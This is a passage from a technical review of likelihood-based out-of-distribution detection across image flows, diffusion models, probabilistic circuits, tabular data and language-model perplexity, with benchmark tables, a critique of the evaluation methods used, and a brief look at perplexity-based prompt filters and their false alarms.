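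Combining typicality with the score statistic improved detection unevenly. For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROCs on MNIST were 0.831 for typicality, 0.882 for the score statistic and 0.937 for the combination. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the combination beat the better of its two parts in only three of five models, and by small margins. It helped more consistently when one test failed. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, typicality had an AUROC of 0.481 on MNIST, but the combination reached 0.860.

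P-values also let a user choose a threshold without out-of-distribution data. Bergamin and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of in-distribution images among those flagged. The limit held for the FashionMNIST models, but for the CIFAR-10 models it held only when it was set high enough.

Dauncey and colleagues found that gradient sizes differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so a few layers dominate any overall measure. Their detector therefore computes a separate squared gradient length for each of Glow's 1,353 layers. It fits a normal distribution to the logarithm of each squared length on held-out familiar images, then adds up the log-densities for a new image, with no settings to tune.

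The tests covered every ordered pair of five datasets (SVHN, CelebA, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet). On single images, the method beat typicality on 17 of the 20 pairs. For the model trained on traffic signs, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.347 to 0.986. The gains were much smaller for models trained on varied photographs. For the model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on CelebA was only 0.516 on single images but 0.953 on batches of five.

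### How much the benchmarks can settle

The table compares these methods on Glows trained on CIFAR-10, with each image tested individually. Morningstar and colleagues tested the first four methods on the same models. The combined test comes from Bergamin and colleagues, who trained two Glows, and the table uses the one with the higher results. The layer-wise method comes from Dauncey and colleagues, who didn't test CIFAR-100. Comparing results across the papers seems reasonable on SVHN because the typicality score's AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.870 in all three.

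| Method | What it needs besides one trained Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Nothing | 0.064 | 0.520 |
| WAIC | Four more Glows | 0.143 | 0.532 |
| Typicality | Average likelihood of the training images | 0.870 | 0.548 |
| DoSE, first version | Three statistics for every training image | 0.973 | 0.569 |
| Typicality and score statistic | Held-out images, gradients of training images | 0.868 | 0.584 |
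| Layer-wise gradients | Held-out images and their gradients | 0.875 | – |

On SVHN, adding gradients to the typicality test barely improves it, and DoSE clearly does better. But SVHN is the dataset that exposed the problem, and everyone who designed a detector after 2018 knew how Glow behaves on it. The 2018 paper had already plotted the latent and volume terms for this pair of datasets. DoSE uses no out-of-distribution images, but its designers could have known from those plots that the two terms would be informative.

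Tuning can be more direct. Choi and colleagues' VAE trained on FashionMNIST detected foreign images poorly, so they reduced the weight of the KL penalty in its training objective to a tenth and reported that this fixed detection. A user without the foreign images would not have known that anything needed fixing. Dauncey and colleagues warn that selective reporting, or tuning to particular foreign datasets, can produce erroneously high results.

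Testing a pair of datasets in only one direction can hide a failure. In the main experiments of Bergamin and colleagues, the length of the gradient, without the Fisher matrix, seemed to work well as a score, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.95 on MNIST and 0.78 to 0.86 on SVHN. But it failed badly when they trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, where the likelihood alone works almost perfectly.

Results also depend on details that papers rarely compare. Bergamin and colleagues trained two Glow models on FashionMNIST, each with a different optimiser. The models fit the data almost equally well, at 3.04 and 3.02 bits per dimension, but the typicality score's AUROC on MNIST was 0.481 for one and 0.699 for the other. Dauncey and colleagues report that even the algorithm used to resize the images can matter.

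Two of the baselines used to evaluate DoSE can mislead. The likelihood from Morningstar and colleagues' FashionMNIST VAE already detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.931, so DoSE's 0.998 isn't evidence that it corrects a reversal. They also tested Ren and colleagues' background-model ratio with Glow. On every out-of-distribution dataset they paired with CIFAR-10, the ratio's AUROC was within 0.001 of the likelihood's. The background model evidently had almost no effect on the ranking, so the comparison is little evidence of how the ratio performs when the background model works as intended.

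In the last column of the table, no method gets far above chance on CIFAR-100. Dauncey and colleagues question whether a detector should be expected to separate varied collections of natural photographs, since they see no meaningful boundary between CIFAR-10 and the reduced ImageNet. That objection is fair if the aim is to recognise a dataset, but the filter was originally meant to protect a classifier from inputs it can't handle. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct answer for a photograph of a lamp, one of the classes in CIFAR-100. For that purpose, distinguishing a lamp from a truck or a frog matters more than rejecting house numbers.

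## Do diffusion models and models of other data fail in the same way?

Most of these repairs were designed for Glow, PixelCNN++ and VAEs. Diffusion models generate much better pictures, but their likelihoods fail on the same images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.091 on SVHN for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, about as bad as Glow's.

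### From noise to a likelihood

A diffusion model learns from images mixed with known amounts of noise. At noise level $t$, training combines an image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so $x_t$ changes from an almost clean image to pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts $\epsilon$, the noise that generation removes step by step. A suitably weighted sum of the squared prediction errors over all noise levels gives an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, apart from a term that hardly depends on the image. An image therefore gets a high likelihood if the network can accurately predict the noise added to it.

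A continuous flow trains on straight lines between noise $z$ and images $x$. Its network $v$ learns to predict the direction $x - z$ from a point on the line. Following $v$ forward turns noise into an image, and following it backward turns an image into noise. The log-likelihood is

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(z) - \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot v(x_t, t)\,dt$$

The integral replaces Glow's volume term and adds up how much the flow expands space along the path. A diffusion model also defines a deterministic path between image and noise, so the same calculation works for it.

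### Errors at low noise levels

Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, plotted the prediction error at each noise level. For a model trained on FashionMNIST, the error on MNIST digits was lower than on FashionMNIST images at low noise levels and higher at high ones. When the noise is faint, the network has to distinguish it from the image's own fine detail, which is easier if the image has little detail. Heavy noise hides the detail, so the network has to rely more on what it has learned about clothes.

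They therefore compare the average error up to a noise level $k$ with the average over all levels:

$$\mathrm{CCLR}(x) = \mathcal{L}^{<k}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{<T}(x)$$

The score is the error at low noise levels minus the overall error, and a low score marks the image as out-of-distribution. Suppose a shirt has an error of 0.30 at low noise levels and 0.15 overall, while a digit has 0.20 and 0.14. The shirt scores 0.15 and the digit scores 0.06, so the digit appears more likely to be out-of-distribution even though its overall error is lower. The low-noise error serves as the reference in a likelihood ratio, so the method doesn't need a second model.

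On MNIST, the score raised the AUROC from 0.784 to 1.000 when $k$ was at most a third of the number of noise levels. The starting AUROC was above 0.5, so it wasn't a reversal. This may be because Goodier and Campbell use absolute errors and give more weight to high noise levels.

Their result on SVHN is harder to accept. They report an AUROC of 0.941 for the overall error and up to 0.964 for the corrected score. But their own plot shows a lower average error for SVHN's house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs at every noise level, so no positive weighting of those levels could give SVHN the higher average error. Reading the score in the wrong direction would turn an AUROC of 0.059, which is close to what other groups have measured for diffusion likelihoods, into 0.941. It is unknown whether this happened. They also tested only two pairs of datasets, each only in the direction where the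 training images are more complex.

### Reconstructions and paths

Other detectors use a diffusion model without its likelihood. One approach adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. Another hides parts of the image and lets the model fill them in. The model should restore images more faithfully when they resemble its training data.

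Heng and colleagues instead propose DiffPath, which follows an image for ten steps as it is turned into noise. DiffPath measures the path's rate of change, given by the network's noise prediction, and its curvature, given by how that prediction changes between steps. It then estimates how common these values are among in-distribution images. The same network can be used for every dataset, even one it wasn't trained on.

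The simplest version uses only the overall size of the curvature. It can't distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from their negatives (AUROC 0.500), because the two paths are mirror images. A version with six statistics, some of which keep the sign, reached an AUROC of 0.994.

The table gives AUROCs from Heng and colleagues, who reran the competing diffusion methods themselves. The multi-level method also uses noise predictions, but needs a separate model for each familiar dataset. The familiar data is CIFAR-10 in the first four columns of results and SVHN in the fifth.

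| Score | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 | Textures | CIFAR-10 (SVHN familiar) | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 | 0.609 | 0.990 | 1,000 |
| Bound corrected for file size | 0.921 | 0.516 | 0.519 | 0.553 | 0.080 | 1,000 |
| Removing added noise | 0.390 | 0.659 | 0.536 | 0.598 | 0.951 | 350 |
| Filling in hidden parts | 0.992 | 0.557 | 0.604 | 0.667 | 0.919 | 10,000 |
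| Multi-level noise predictions | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.615 | 0.986 | 0.976 | 10 |
| DiffPath, trained on ImageNet | 0.856 | 0.502 | 0.580 | 0.841 | 0.943 | 10 |
| DiffPath, trained on CelebA | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.590 | 0.923 | 0.939 | 10 |

DiffPath detects textures, where the likelihood is a weak detector and Li and colleagues saw a larger diffusion model fail. But the multi-level method does better in every column, so DiffPath's main advantage is that it needs only one network. No method does much better than chance on CIFAR-100.

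The score of 0.502 on CelebA was 0.999 before Heng and colleagues corrected a mistake in the usual procedure. Their ImageNet model takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, so they had to enlarge the CIFAR-10 photographs, which blurred them, and shrink the CelebA faces, which did not. The detector was separating the two datasets by their blur. Reducing the faces to 32 by 32 pixels before enlarging both sets removed the difference in blur, and with it almost all of the detector's apparent success on this pair.

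*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested DiffPath on scientific data, using diffusion models trained on the familiar data. DiffPath scored marginally higher than the paper's own method.

### Checking the noise

Signal in the Noise, the method by which Bomatter and colleagues test whether a continuous flow turns an image into proper Gaussian noise, works as follows:

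1. Run the flow backward to get the image's 3,072 noise values.
2. Compute the Anderson-Darling statistic, which measures how far the distribution of these values is from a standard Gaussian.
3. Compute the power spectrum of the values, which shows how strongly each frequency is present, and divide its standard deviation by its mean. Uncorrelated noise gives a ratio of about 1, and repeating patterns give more.
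4. Find the share of held-out familiar images with a lower value of each statistic, and use the larger share as the anomaly score.

Noise values that alternate between +1 and −1 have a typical log-density, but all their power lies in one frequency, and the ratio is about 55.

Bomatter and colleagues also altered CIFAR-10 test photographs in 19 ways and tried to detect the altered copies. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

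| Alteration | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Snow | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

JPEG compression is the clearest case of a change that likelihood misses, and the method improves on likelihood there. But compression leaves the subject of the picture intact, so this gain doesn't show that the method recognises unfamiliar content. Bomatter and colleagues didn't test CIFAR-100.

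They also prove that a user can control the false alarm rate using only familiar images. The guarantee is loose at realistic sample sizes. With the 5,000 images they held out from CIFAR-10 and a target of 5%, the theorem ensures only that, with 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 20%. The rate they measured, however, stayed close to the target.

They ran all these comparisons themselves, on their own flow models. DoSE had an AUROC of 0.802 on SVHN in their experiments but 0.973 in its developers' experiments with Glow, so a method's rank may depend on the underlying model. They didn't test DiffPath, which relies on nearly the opposite assumption, that a diffusion model brings even out-of-distribution images close to Gaussian noise. Both assumptions can hold if the result looks like noise but keeps faint traces of the image, which Heng and colleagues noticed in some of their examples.

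### Using every part of a probabilistic circuit

A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution over many variables by multiplying and averaging simpler ones. Each node gives the exact probability of some of the variables, and the final node, the root, gives the likelihood of the whole record. Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the other nodes as well. For a batch of $T$ records, they compute

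$$d = \left\|\mu_P - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(x_t)\right\|$$

where $L(x)$ lists the probabilities at selected nodes and $\mu_P$ is its expected value under the circuit. The circuit gives $\mu_P$ exactly and also an approximate threshold for $d$, so the test needs no held-out data.

Suppose a circuit models two independent coins that land heads with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. On data from this distribution, it assigns outcomes an average probability of 0.43. In an out-of-distribution batch, the first coin always lands heads and the second lands heads 37% of the time. The average at the root is still 0.43, but the average for the first coin rises from 0.82 to 0.90 and the average for the second falls from 0.52 to 0.47.

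Bhumika and colleagues trained circuits on one class of a dataset and treated the other classes as out-of-distribution. The table gives results on five tabular datasets, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples directly, without a likelihood.

| Batch | All selected nodes | Root likelihood | Typicality | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 foreign record, flagged | 4% | 9% | 12% | 3% |
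| 10 foreign records, flagged | 72% | 28% | 35% | 68% |
| 100 foreign records, flagged | 99% | 54% | 61% | 98% |
| 1,000 familiar records, wrongly flagged | 18% | 45% | 75% | 81% |

The node test is useless on single records but much better than root likelihood on batches. However, the comparison favours the node test because it uses exact expected values, while the other methods had to estimate theirs from a sample no larger than the test batch. A typicality test on ten records had only ten reference records, whereas Nalisnick and colleagues used the whole training set. The node test's small lead over MMD is also uncertain, because it had a detection rate of only 37% for batches of ten in a separate experiment in the node test paper, which also averaged over the tabular datasets and used the same kinds of nodes.

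The test also depends on how well the circuit fits the data. On black-and-white MNIST digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, the test wrongly flagged 18% of batches of 1,000 familiar digits. At the full 28 by 28 pixels, it wrongly flagged 82%, because small errors in the model add up across nodes.

### Tables of measurements

Plain likelihood does much better on ordinary tabular data, as Choi and colleagues' results on credit card fraud already suggested. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon tested a constant-volume flow on all 47 tabular datasets in the ADBench benchmark. Its likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best of 13 other detectors. They chose each detector's settings by its results on these same datasets, so all the averages are probably too high.

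They call a failure counterintuitive only if most other detectors do better on the same dataset and each of those does so by a clear margin. The flow had no such failure on any of the 47 datasets. This test is lenient, because a failure doesn't count if even one of the better detectors leads by only a tiny margin. But a simple count is almost as favourable to the flow. Its AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, on only one dataset, "yeast", where eight of the other 13 detectors also scored below 0.5.

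The first of two reasons Kim, Phee and Yoon give is that tables have fewer dimensions. They show that when the foreign data's entropy is low enough to cause a reversal, the reversal can grow with the number of dimensions. If the values in each column are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 for normal records and 0.5 for anomalies, likelihood's AUROC falls from 0.295 with one column to 0.020 with ten. If the anomalies have a standard deviation of 2 instead, the AUROC rises from 0.705 to 0.980. So more dimensions strengthen the existing ranking, whether it is right or wrong, and ten columns are enough for a severe reversal.

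Their experiment on images fits this. They rewrote images as nearly independent components and kept between 30 and 1,024 of them. As the number of components fell, the AUROC rose from 0.121 to 0.471 for a flow trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN, and fell from 0.992 to 0.852 for one trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. Both results moved toward chance, but the CelebA flow still usually assigned SVHN images higher likelihood than CelebA images, so low dimension alone can't explain why likelihood works so well on tabular data.

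The second reason is that the columns of a table depend less on one another than neighbouring pixels do. To measure this, Kim, Phee and Yoon divide the estimated intrinsic dimension by the number of columns. This ratio is about 0.4% for CIFAR-10 and at most 2% for the other image datasets they list, but 42% for a table of satellite measurements and 70% for one of gamma-ray events. Of the 28 tables where the flow didn't rank first or second, 82% had a ratio below 50%, but that means little without the same figure for the other 19 tables. CIFAR-10 features from a pretrained network have a ratio of only about 4.5%, yet the flow had an AUROC of 0.953 on them, so a low ratio alone doesn't make likelihood fail.

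The structure that normal and anomalous records share may matter more. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other in both photographs and images of house numbers, but no similar rule links the amount of a payment to its time of day, so what a model learns from normal payments may not help it predict fraudulent ones. When it doesn't help, the KL divergence in the entropy identity is large. In many tables, fraud and faults are probably also more varied than normal records, which raises their entropy.

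Likelihood barely beat chance on bacterial DNA, so its failures aren't limited to photographs, but it has worked on some complex scientific data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) reports that a diffusion model's likelihoods fell as molecular complexes became less like the training data. Across eight datasets, lower median likelihoods were also associated with larger errors by a separate prediction model. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) found a similar relation between likelihood and prediction error, but it became clear only after long training.

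These successes depend on the kind of anomaly as well as the kind of data. If a sensor gets stuck at its average reading, a model could assign a very high likelihood to a long record of those readings, just as Glow does to a plain grey square.

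## Does perplexity reveal abnormal text?

Like PixelCNN, a language model gives an exact probability, which it builds up by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The arguments about changing coordinates therefore don't directly apply, but the problem of predictable inputs remains, and text can be very predictable. Detectors usually convert the probability into perplexity, which measures how hard the text is to predict per token:

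$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0001, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. The sentence was as hard to predict as one in which every token is an even choice among ten. A perplexity filter flags text whose perplexity is too high.

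### Short text and repetitive text

Each additional token multiplies a text's total probability by a number below one, so short texts tend to have higher total probabilities than long ones. An ordinary 200-token text with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of $10^{-200}$. A 20-token string with a perplexity of 100 is much harder to predict, but its probability is $10^{-40}$, which is $10^{160}$ times higher.

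Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, observed this with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They fine-tuned (further trained) it on paragraph-long film reviews from IMDB, then tried to detect as out-of-distribution the film reviews in SST-2, which are one or two sentences long. Total log-likelihood had an AUROC near 0, while perplexity had an AUROC of 0.969.

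Dividing by the length removes this bias but leaves a bias toward repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Suppose a text starts with a ten-token phrase that has a perplexity of 10, then repeats the phrase 19 times, and the model assigns each repeated token a probability of 0.95. The perplexity of all 200 tokens is about 1.18, so a perplexity filter would accept this text more readily than almost anything a person would write.

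### What the most probable text looks like

Researchers working on text generation encountered both biases around the time that others found the reversal in images. A translation system usually looks for a probable translation with beam search, which keeps only a few of the most probable partial translations at each step and can therefore miss the most probable complete one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search algorithm that always finds the most probable translation. A partial translation can only become less probable as it grows, so the algorithm can drop any that is already less probable than the most probable complete translation found so far.

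"On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors: Cat Got Your Tongue?" reports an exact search for a translation system's most probable German output for each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, that output was empty. Beam search with ten candidates never returned an empty translation, but only because it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences. With three other systems, the share of empty translations ranged from 25.8% to 47.7%. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty.

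When Stahlberg and Byrne excluded very short translations, the most probable ones clustered just above the minimum length. Dividing the log-probability by the length gave translations that were about the right length but still slightly worse than those from beam search.

*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) traces part of the effect to label smoothing, a common training technique that deliberately makes a model less confident, and reports that it lowers the probability of each correct token by about 0.05. If that takes every token from 0.60 to 0.55, a translation of 40 tokens becomes about 32 times less probable, while an empty translation is reduced only once, on the token that ends the text.

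In open-ended writing, the text that a language model assigns the highest probability tends to repeat in a loop. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, using several methods of choosing the next token. The table gives the perplexity of each method's continuations under the same model and the share that ended in a phrase repeated at least three times.

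| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Always the most probable token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even random ones, a language model gave the phrase a higher probability each time it was repeated. They conjecture that human text isn't the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models with the same training objective are unlikely to change this.

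The typical set offers a simpler reason, since even a perfect model rarely samples its most probable outputs. But it can't explain why randomly sampled text had a higher perplexity than human text. The two would match under a perfect model, so GPT-2 evidently gives too much probability to unsuitable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which avoids most of these tokens by sampling only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, here 0.95.

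### Bad outputs from a perfect model

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that the most probable output can be bad even if the model has no error. Suppose a scientific paper could have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, but a small share $\epsilon$ of the training examples is split evenly among ten bad outputs. A perfect model gives each bad output a probability of $\epsilon/10$ and each good abstract a probability of $(1-\epsilon)/2^{100}$. Each bad output is therefore more probable than any good abstract when $\epsilon$ exceeds $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$.

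If one training example in a trillion is bad, this model will produce a bad output once in a trillion samples. Yet each bad output is about $10^{17}$ times more probable than any particular good abstract. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, by contrast, a third of the examples would have to be bad. These bad outputs are the textual counterpart of the dense region of images that a model never generates.

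It fits the results on longer sentences, which have more possible translations. But contaminated data can't be the whole explanation, because the system studied in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* had no empty translations in its training data.

Yoshida and colleagues also took three models with seven billion parameters each and searched for their most probable replies to 1,000 instructions. The most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions. The figures were 16% and 7.7% with Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on complete replies. LLaMA's non-empty replies often repeated the prompt. Most of them were to factual questions with one answer, as the argument predicts.

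A few strings seem to cause the problem. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed a translation model's output length, the most probable translations of up to 12 tokens were nearly always fluent if that length was sufficient.

These models are small by current standards, and an exact search takes much more computation as models grow. Loops remain a practical problem. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which presents small language models that transcribe documents, describes them as a fault with no single cause and no direct fix. The training data is one contributor. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) reports a strong correlation, across five datasets, between repetition in the training text and repetition in the generated text.

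### New topics and new styles

Perplexity may still be useful for detection, since most foreign text is neither empty nor a loop. Arora, Huang and He tested it on ordinary text, grouping foreign examples by what had changed. A semantic shift changes the features that determine the label, as when news articles belong to categories absent from training. A background shift changes the style or setting, but the label still depends on the same features, as when a model trained on film reviews receives restaurant reviews.

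They compared the perplexity of a fine-tuned GPT-2 with the confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier of about the same size. The table gives AUROCs for some of their dataset pairs. Each example in SNLI, MNLI and RTE is a pair of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether one follows from the other.

| Familiar text | Foreign text | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
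| News, five categories | News, 36 other categories | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Wikipedia, four classes | Wikipedia, ten other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| SST-2 | Yelp reviews of businesses | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| SNLI | RTE | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |

Classifier confidence detected both semantic shifts better than perplexity did, but perplexity was better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. Arora and colleagues explain that a classifier learns to ignore whatever doesn't affect the label, so a change of style barely alters its confidence. Perplexity depends on every token, and most tokens in a news article have little to do with its category.

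Whether a detector should flag a change of style depends on how well the classifier handles it. The classifier trained on SST-2 labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% on SST-2 itself, so rejecting the reviews would have been pointless. But the SNLI classifier's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on RTE, and there perplexity was a useful warning and a more reliable one than confidence.

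Perplexity failed outright on several test sets that other researchers had built to expose weaknesses in classifiers. One set adds "and true is true" five times to an MNLI example. With MNLI as the familiar data, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196. Another set changes one word of a sentence to its opposite and presents the two versions as a pair. The second sentence is almost a copy of the first, so it is easy to predict, and the AUROC was 0.045. This reversal of the expected ranking is about as strong as Glow's on images of house numbers, and the cause is similar.

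A classifier trained on examples from both sources, using only which words occur, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the repeated phrases and 0.973 on the opposites. The difference was therefore easy to detect with examples from both sources to train on.

### Summaries and translations

A summarisation or translation model generates an output $y$ from an input $x$, and the obvious score is the perplexity of that output, computed from $p(y \mid x)$. Unlike Bishop's rule, this score measures how predictable the output is rather than how familiar the input is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested it with a model fine-tuned to summarise BBC news and another trained to translate English into French.

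They propose a score based on embeddings, the vectors that a network computes for each token. They average the vectors of a text and fit a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the averages from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance then measures how far a new average $z$ lies from the mean, taking into account how much the data vary in each direction:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

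The relative distance subtracts the same quantity for a second Gaussian, fitted to embeddings from a broad collection of web text:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

Apart from constants, $\mathrm{MD}(z)$ is twice the negative log-density of the Gaussian. The method therefore still uses likelihood, but applies it to embeddings and includes a background model. The table gives AUROCs, with both scores computed from the output.

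| Task | Foreign text | Perplexity | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| Summaries | News from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Summaries | Stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Translation | Information technology | 0.343 | 0.951 |
| Translation | Film and television subtitles | 0.359 | 0.959 |
| Translation | The Koran | 0.657 | 0.939 |
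| Translation | Law | 0.392 | 0.355 |

The summarisation model's perplexity was lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on the BBC articles it was trained for. One reason may be that, given a CNN article, the model often wrote "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary, and a stock sentence like this is probably very easy to predict. In such cases, low perplexity shows only that the model strongly favours one output.

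Relative distance did much better on most of the datasets but failed on legal text. Ren, Luo and colleagues suggest this may be because the legal text shared more individual words with the training data (48.8%) than any other test set did.

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated the perplexity test with the same kind of summarisation model. Perplexity's AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles was 0.417. A threshold that accepted 95% of the BBC articles also accepted 78% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

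AP-OOD also criticises averaging a text's token embeddings. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens with embeddings near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while every foreign text has two near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text have averages close to zero, so no distance between averages can separate them. The paper's method instead learns weighted averages that emphasise particular tokens. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, it reached an AUROC of 0.935 using the output and 0.975 using the input.

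### A base model as the reference

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, keep the likelihood of the text itself but compare two models. Many organisations take a general language model, the base model, and fine-tune it on their own documents. If $p_\theta$ is the base model and $p_{\theta'}$ the fine-tuned one, the score is

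$$S(x) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)}$$

A high value marks the text as out-of-distribution, because fine-tuning barely raised its likelihood. The base model represents human language in general, so the detector needs no out-of-distribution examples or extra training. The table gives AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

| Familiar text | Foreign text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
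| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | SST-2 | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant (SNIPS) | Two other kinds of request | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | Requests outside its scope | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compare the result of 0.008 to the reversal in images. They note that newsgroup posts are much longer than SST-2's sentences and conclude that language models tend to give short sentences higher likelihoods. But the total likelihood of any text falls as the text gets longer, so the result is weak evidence of a reversal like the one seen with images of house numbers. Perplexity, which adjusts for length, would have been a fairer baseline.

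Length may also help the ratio on this pair. The log-ratio sums a small difference over every token, so a long familiar post can accumulate much more evidence than a short sentence. The results on SNIPS and CLINC150 are more convincing because those requests come from the same kind of source. On CLINC150, however, a detector that used the labels of the familiar requests had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.917 for the ratio.

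The ratio detected spam text messages less well than likelihood did. Spam often contains deliberate misspellings, which are improbable under both models, so dividing one likelihood by the other cancels the signal that distinguishes spam. Fine-tuning the reference model on examples of spam raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 1.000. The choice of reference model matters for the same reason it does with images.

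The ratio also failed on short questions. For MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics problems, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 0.130 when mathematics questions were the familiar data and general yes-or-no questions were the unfamiliar data. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore let the model answer first and computed the ratio on the answer. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, for example, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states that have them and answered "30".

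Scoring the answer raised the AUROC to 0.614. For a model specialised in law, the same change raised it from 0.387 to 0.888. The AUROC for the answer's ratio stayed above 0.5 in all the tests of this kind reported in the main text, but results for mathematics were still poor.

### Filtering prompts

Some developers use perplexity to screen the prompts that users send to a language model. Such a filter can catch garbled strings. This is consistent with the text-message results, where plain likelihood detected the misspelled spam with a false-positive rate of 8.8% at a true-positive rate of 95%. But the filter can't catch harmful requests in ordinary prose, because their wording is not improbable.

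The filter also flags harmless text that is unusual. Arora, Huang and He measured false alarms on ordinary English rather than prompts, using five genres: fiction, government documents, Slate magazine articles, telephone conversations and travel writing. They treated each genre in turn as familiar and tried to detect each of the other four. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar genre, the perplexity filter had to reject between 29.1% and 90.6% of the familiar one, depending on the pair.

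The better perplexity separates two genres, the more harmless text a prompt filter based on it may reject. With SST-2 as the familiar data, the threshold that rejected only 5.2% of film-review sentences also rejected 95% of Yelp reviews. That is a good result if the goal is to detect a new source, but a filter against abuse would be rejecting harmless reviews.

A general language model is trained on far more genres than a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews, so its false-positive rate on everyday prompts is probably much lower. Text in a rare language or a list of serial numbers could still have high perplexity. Because abnormal prompts are rare, even a low false-positive rate matters. If one prompt in 1,000 is abnormal and a filter catches 95% of these with a false-positive rate of 5%, about 98% of the prompts it flags are normal.

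### Machine-written text

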